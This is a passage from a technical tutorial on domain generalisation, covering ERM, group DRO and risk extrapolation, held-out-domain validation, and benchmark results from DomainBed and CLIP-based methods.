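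Their conclusion is plausible, but ERM's optimality in the game is weaker evidence for it than they suggest, because the game and the usual experiments measure different things. In the coloured digits example, a learner could choose between shape and colour and treat the two training domains as past rounds. Colour's errors add up to 30 points and shape's to 50, so ERM picks colour. After one round in the 90% domain, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the totals are 120 for colour and 75 for shape. ERM then switches to shape and stays there for as long as the 90% domain keeps appearing. Its regret against shape is 65 percentage points, all from that first round, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

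An experiment on Colored MNIST is only that first round, so ERM can have low regret in the repeated game and still fail the experiment. This can happen even if the reweighting model describes the shift perfectly, as it does here with $\alpha=7$. Shifts that no weighted sum can describe, such as a change in a drug dose that was the same in every training hospital, are more direct evidence against reweighting.

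### Other ways to count

Later work states the hardness result more broadly than the proof allows. *Iterative Feature Matching*, by Chen and colleagues including Rosenfeld and Risteski, summarises the game as showing that generalising beyond the convex hull is NP-hard. That holds when the adversary may use signed measures, but not for every set that extends beyond the hull. The paper's own analysis counts training domains and does not use regret.

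*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* also counts training domains, and assumes they are drawn at random. It mentions separate meta-learning research in which a learner meets tasks one after another and uses its experience to tune a starting point or learning rate. This setting is closer to the repeated game, but the learner gets data from each new task before it has to perform well on it.

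Yang and colleagues contrast their measure, the number of stages a learner must see before it knows the rule everywhere, with the measure used in online learning, the number of mistakes. The two measures can differ greatly. For the class that contains "always no" and every rule with a single "yes", no fixed number of stages is enough. But a learner that answers "no" until it sees a "yes" makes at most one mistake, since that mistake reveals the rule.

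In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) return to a single round and let an adversary choose both the training domains and the test domain, without assuming any connection between them. The name refers to diagnostic tools that well-funded hospitals develop and rural clinics then use. Each training domain rules out all predictors whose error there exceeds a threshold $\tau$. On any unseen domain, the learner's error must be at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of the worst remaining predictor.

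With the coloured digits and a threshold of 26%, training flip rates of 10% and 20% rule out neither colour nor shape, so the guarantee for the 90% domain is an error of $90\%+\varepsilon$, which is almost worthless. Adding a training domain with a flip rate of 30% rules out colour and improves the guarantee to $25\%+\varepsilon$, if these are the only two rules. An extra training domain can only improve the guarantee here, as one would expect of additional evidence, whereas in the one-round min-max game it can only raise the value.

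Dwork and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of labelled examples. Suppose that some predictor has an error of at most $\tau_0<\tau$ in all $k$ training domains. For classes of VC dimension $d$ and a failure probability of $\delta$, the number needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\tau}{(\tau-\tau_0)^2}\,k\,\bigl(d+\log(1/\delta)\bigr).$$

Because $k$ multiplies $d$, the saving that multi-distribution learning achieves by sharing examples between domains disappears. Most of it returns if the comparison also includes predictors that exceed the threshold in a small fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains, because $1/\gamma$ then replaces $k$. With 100 training domains and exceptions allowed in ten of them, the factor falls from 100 to about 10. However, the guarantee is weaker because the learner is now compared with the worst predictor in a larger set.

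They also examine the case where the learner gets some labelled data from the test domain, as it does after every round of the repeated game. In the worst case, such data do not reduce the number of training examples needed until there are about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ test-domain examples, which is enough to learn the test domain from scratch. For $d=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is roughly 400,000 examples, ignoring constants. The repeated game omits this data requirement because the learner sees each test domain's entire risk function as soon as the round ends.

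## Checking the model against held-out domains

A set of test domains is an assumption, and data from the training domains cannot confirm it. But a user with several domains can treat some of them as unseen and find out whether the assumption would have worked for them. The procedure is:

1. Set one domain aside as the test domain and do not look at it.
2. Hold out each remaining domain in turn. Train on the others with several values of $\alpha$ or $\gamma$, and keep the value that does best on the held-out domains.
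3. Retrain on all the remaining domains with that value, and measure the risk in the test domain.
4. Do the same for ERM, with the same network and as many attempts at tuning it.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains as the test domain.

Holding out whole domains is important to test extrapolation. A random sample from every domain is a mixture of those domains, so testing on it measures interpolation.

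### Choosing $\alpha$ or $\gamma$

Suppose that, in step 2, three domains of coloured digits remain, with flip rates of 10%, 15% and 30%, and that the learner chooses between the colour rule and the shape rule. The errors on the held-out domains are:

| Held-out flip rate | ERM (%) | Group DRO, $\alpha=0$ (%) | MM-REx, $\alpha=3$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 15% | 15 | 25 | 25 |
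| 30% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Average | 18.3 | 26.7 | 25 |
| Worst | 30 | 30 | 25 |

ERM performs best on average, while $\alpha=3$ performs best in the worst case, so validation has to use the same criterion as the final application. Only the first and last rows test extrapolation. The 15% domain lies between the other two, so holding it out tests interpolation.

The chosen $\alpha$ needs adjusting before the final training run, because the same $\alpha$ stretches the hull further when there are more domains. For example, $\alpha=3$ with two training domains stretches the hull sevenfold, as does $\alpha=2$ with all three.

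The procedure needs at least four domains: two for training, one for validation and one for testing. With a single training domain, the MM-REx objective equals that domain's risk whatever the value of $\alpha$, and there are no differences between domains for anchor regression and causal regularisation to enlarge. Colored MNIST has only two training domains, which is too few to choose $\alpha$ with this procedure.

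A user with too few domains can reuse a setting tuned on a related problem. In their robot-control experiments, Krueger and colleagues tuned their methods on one task and used the same settings on two others. This avoids looking at the test domain, but it works only if the right amount of caution is similar in both problems.

### One set of weights for every predictor

Accuracy on a held-out domain shows whether a method worked, but not whether its model of shift was right. Linearity provides a more direct test of the model behind group DRO and risk extrapolation. (The test is derived here and does not come from the papers.) If the held-out domain $q$ is an affine combination of the training domains, then every fixed predictor $f$ satisfies

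$$R_q(f)=\sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e R_e(f),\qquad \sum_{e=1}^{E}\lambda_e=1,$$

with the same weights $\lambda_e$. The weights depend on the domains and not on the predictor. A user can therefore measure the risks of several predictors in every domain, solve for the weights, and see whether one set fits them all.

In the running example, the weights are 8 for the 20% domain and −7 for the 10% domain:

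| Rule | Error, flip rate 20% (%) | Error, flip rate 10% (%) | Predicted error, weights 8 and −7 (%) | Actual error, flip rate 90% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Shape | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reversed colour | 80 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

One set of weights reproduces all three errors. The third row, for reversed colour, adds little evidence, because the errors of a rule and its opposite always sum to 100%, so any weights that fit colour also fit reversed colour. The shape rule does test the model, because its training errors are equal and the model therefore predicts an error of 25% whatever the weights are.

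Now suppose that the held-out digits have a flip rate of 30% and are also smudged, so that shape is wrong 60% of the time, independently of colour. Add a cautious rule that answers "high" only when shape and colour both indicate a high digit:

| Rule | Error, flip rate 20% (%) | Error, flip rate 10% (%) | Error, smudged domain (%) | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2 and −1 |
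| Cautious rule | 22.5 | 17.5 | 45 | 5.5 and −4.5 |
| Shape | 25 | 25 | 60 | None |

The weights differ between predictors, so the smudged domain is not an affine combination of the training domains and no $\alpha$ would include it. A user who tested only the colour rule would have concluded that $\alpha=1$ was enough.

With $E$ training domains there are $E-1$ free weights, so the test needs at least $E$ predictors, and their risks must vary across domains in different ways. Networks trained by similar methods tend to make similar mistakes, so it helps to include some deliberately odd predictors, such as one that uses only the background of each image. The risks must be measured on examples not used in training, because a network's error on images it has memorised is lower than its true risk.

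Sampling error also matters, especially when the weights are large. With 10,000 images from each domain, the predicted 90% for colour has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, so sampling error could explain a discrepancy of five points. In the smudged domain, however, the 35-point gap between shape's predicted and actual error is more than 30 times its standard error.

When one set of weights fits, the most negative weight determines how large $\alpha$ must be for the set of modelled domains to include the held-out domain. For the original test domain, $\alpha$ must be at least 7.

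A good fit doesn't prove that the model is right, because the domain may also have changed in ways that don't affect any of the predictors. The test also uses labels from the held-out domain, so anyone who adjusts the method afterwards needs another domain for the final comparison.

For causal regularisation, the corresponding check is to find the smallest $\gamma$ at which the held-out domain belongs to $\mathcal{C}_\gamma$. If no $\gamma$ is large enough, as with the reversed relation in the earlier one-input example, the model is wrong for that domain.

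### DomainBed

For years, researchers compared domain generalisation methods using different networks, datasets and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced DomainBed in 2020 to compare the methods under the same conditions. The first version compared nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

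Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compare three such rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on fresh examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test domain is similar to them.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation picks the settings that do best on average when each training domain is held out in turn. It assumes that all the domains come from a common source.
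- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, picks the settings with the highest accuracy on examples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, and they limit each method to 20 looks at the test domain.

Averaged over the seven datasets, the accuracies were:

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM (%) | Group DRO (%) | IRM (%) | Best method (%) |
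|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD make a network's internal features have similar distributions in every domain. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. ERM's own average can differ by almost half a point between papers. *SAND-mask* (2021), a paper on another method, lists DomainBed averages for ERM of 66.6% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with test-domain validation.

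On four datasets, a well-tuned ERM also outperformed the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in the literature. On Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, it scored 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best earlier method. They suggest that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explain the improvement. Many earlier gains may therefore have been over a weak version of ERM. They do not claim that no method can beat ERM, and they point out that the other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

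Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation, mostly because of Colored MNIST. ERM's accuracy on that dataset fell from 52.0% to 34.2%, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which its average fell. Colored MNIST has only three domains. With one held out for testing and another for validation, each trial run trained on a single domain, so it could not show how well the settings would work when training on two.

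Training-domain validation, by contrast, penalises the caution that extrapolation may require. With the original coloured digits, it favours colour over shape, so a user who follows it will keep $\alpha$ below 0.5 even if the test domain has a flip rate of 90%.

Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on the four cheapest DomainBed datasets, using training-domain validation, and took the figures for ERM and IRM from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz:

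| Accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Over the four datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and V-REx 70.6%, so the comparison shows no benefit from equalising the risks.

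The scores of about 52% on Colored MNIST are close to chance because they average results from three different test domains. If ERM trains on the 90% domain and one of the others, colour is unreliable in the pooled data, so the shape rule is best and scores 75% in the held-out domain. If the 90% domain is held out, ERM predicts from colour and scores 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%.

### Newer results with pretrained networks

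The gaps between training methods remain small when they share an older network. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) compares 15 methods that all start from ResNet-50, the network DomainBed used for its photographic datasets. Terra Incognita, the last dataset below, contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations.

| Accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Average |
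|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.1 | 74.5 | 67.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| EQRM | 84.0 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 45.0 | 68.1 |
| RDM | 85.3 | 74.6 | 68.0 | 49.5 | 69.4 |
| CPCANet | 85.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 69.5 |

CPCANet, an earlier method by Chen and Seghouane that looks for patterns of variation common to all domains, has the highest average, but it is only 0.8 points above ERM. Two of the methods work with the training risks. EQRM, the quantile method of Eastwood and colleagues, extrapolates beyond the largest training risk and scores 0.6 points below ERM. RDM makes the distribution of losses similar across domains without extrapolating the risks, and scores 0.7 points above ERM. The comparison does not include MM-REx or V-REx.

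Changing the network has a much larger effect. Chen and Seghouane's new method averages 69.2% with ResNet-50 and 77.2% with the largest version of VMamba, a newer architecture. They give no ERM result for VMamba, so it is unclear how much of the 77.2% comes from their method.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, change the optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's parameters. Their optimiser balances how much each parameter contributes to generalisation and does not use extrapolated risks. They report that it beats standard optimisers on five DomainBed datasets.

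Some methods beat ERM by a large margin when they start from CLIP, a network trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested an open version of CLIP on five DomainBed datasets. They split the test images by alignment, which measures how closely CLIP matches an image to a caption with the correct label before any further training.

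| Accuracy (%) | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO with MPA | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood beats ERM by 12.6 points, but ERM is a weak baseline here, since it does worse than CLIP with no further training. CLIPood beats that version of CLIP by 6.6 points. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings without searching for better ones, so their ERM may not be well tuned.

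The successful methods mostly preserve what the network has already learned. CLIPood keeps the parameters and outputs close to those of the original network. MIRO does the same for the internal features, and MPA averages the parameters over the course of training. None of the compared methods uses risk extrapolation, so the results do not show whether it would help a network like CLIP.

### Whether the test domains were unseen

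A domain absent from a network's fine-tuning data may still appear in the web data used to pretrain it. Teterwak and colleagues found close matches to test images in CLIP's training data. Sketches may therefore lie outside the hull of the photographs and paintings used for fine-tuning but inside the hull of all the network's training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues more generally that web-scale training data probably covers most domains in existing benchmarks.

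*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested CLIP after training it only on natural images. Without renditions such as drawings in its training data, CLIP did much worse on them at test time, across training sets of different sizes. Good results on sketches are therefore weak evidence that a network can extrapolate to a new style.

Teterwak and colleagues found that an image's similarity to its nearest match in the original training data predicted accuracy only weakly, while alignment predicted it well. CLIPood's accuracy falls by 27.6 points from the well-aligned images to the poorly aligned ones. A network that also trained on the test domain loses 15.2 points, so some of the drop reflects harder images. But the gap between CLIPood and that network grows from 6.3 points to 18.7, so current methods have the most room to improve on images where the original training helps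 least.

Other recent work loosens the definition of an unseen domain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, train a separate classifier for each training domain and average the classifiers' outputs, giving more weight to domains that resemble the test domain. They report gains on satellite images and wildlife photographs. However, the method needs unlabelled images from the test domain to calculate the weights, so its results are not directly comparable with those of methods that use no test-domain data in advance.

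A benchmark can also control the shift directly. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends DomainBed to texts from different sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. It resamples the notes so that the link between site and label moves steadily further from the one in training. (Its parameter $\alpha$ is a ratio of label frequencies, unrelated to negative weights.) Tan and colleagues report that ERM fails under such shifts, even with oracle selection, and that removing the link between site and label from the training data remains a strong baseline.

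With two sites and two labels, each of these test sets mixes the same four groups in new proportions, so the convex hull of the four groups contains every test set, however large the shift. The toolkit can show how a method performs under a known kind of shift, but not whether real notes from a new hospital would differ in the same way.

### Signs of a bad choice

A gain that appears only after tuning on the test domain is a warning sign. On DomainBed's Colored MNIST, IRM scored 0.2 points below ERM with training-domain validation and 11.7 points above it with test-domain validation. IRM can learn to ignore colour, but someone without access to the test domain would not have found the settings that make it do so. REx's favourable Colored MNIST results have the same problem.

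Results that reverse when a different domain is held out suggest that the method suits one particular shift rather than domain generalisation as a whole. In Chen and Seghouane's results on Terra Incognita, CPCANet is 5.5 points behind ERM at one camera location and 5.8 points ahead at another. These differences are not visible in its average lead of 1.3 points. However, ERM's standard error at the first location is 4.4 points, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

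Even the ranking by average can reverse between sets of runs. In the summary above, EQRM is 4.0 points behind ERM on Terra Incognita. In the paper's detailed results, which take ERM's figures from DomainBed, EQRM is 1.7 points ahead. A one-point lead on this dataset is therefore no reason to prefer a model of shift.

Another bad sign is that robust training raises the risk in every domain, including the held-out ones. This may mean that the domains differ in label noise, which risk extrapolation handles badly. A higher training risk alone is not a problem, since the shape rule also has a higher training risk than the colour rule.

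To test whether noise is the cause, the user can train a separate predictor on each training domain and measure its risk on fresh examples from that domain. If these predictors also do much worse in some domains than in others, the differences in risk probably come from the domains themselves, and minimising the worst-case excess risk is a better choice than equalising the risks.
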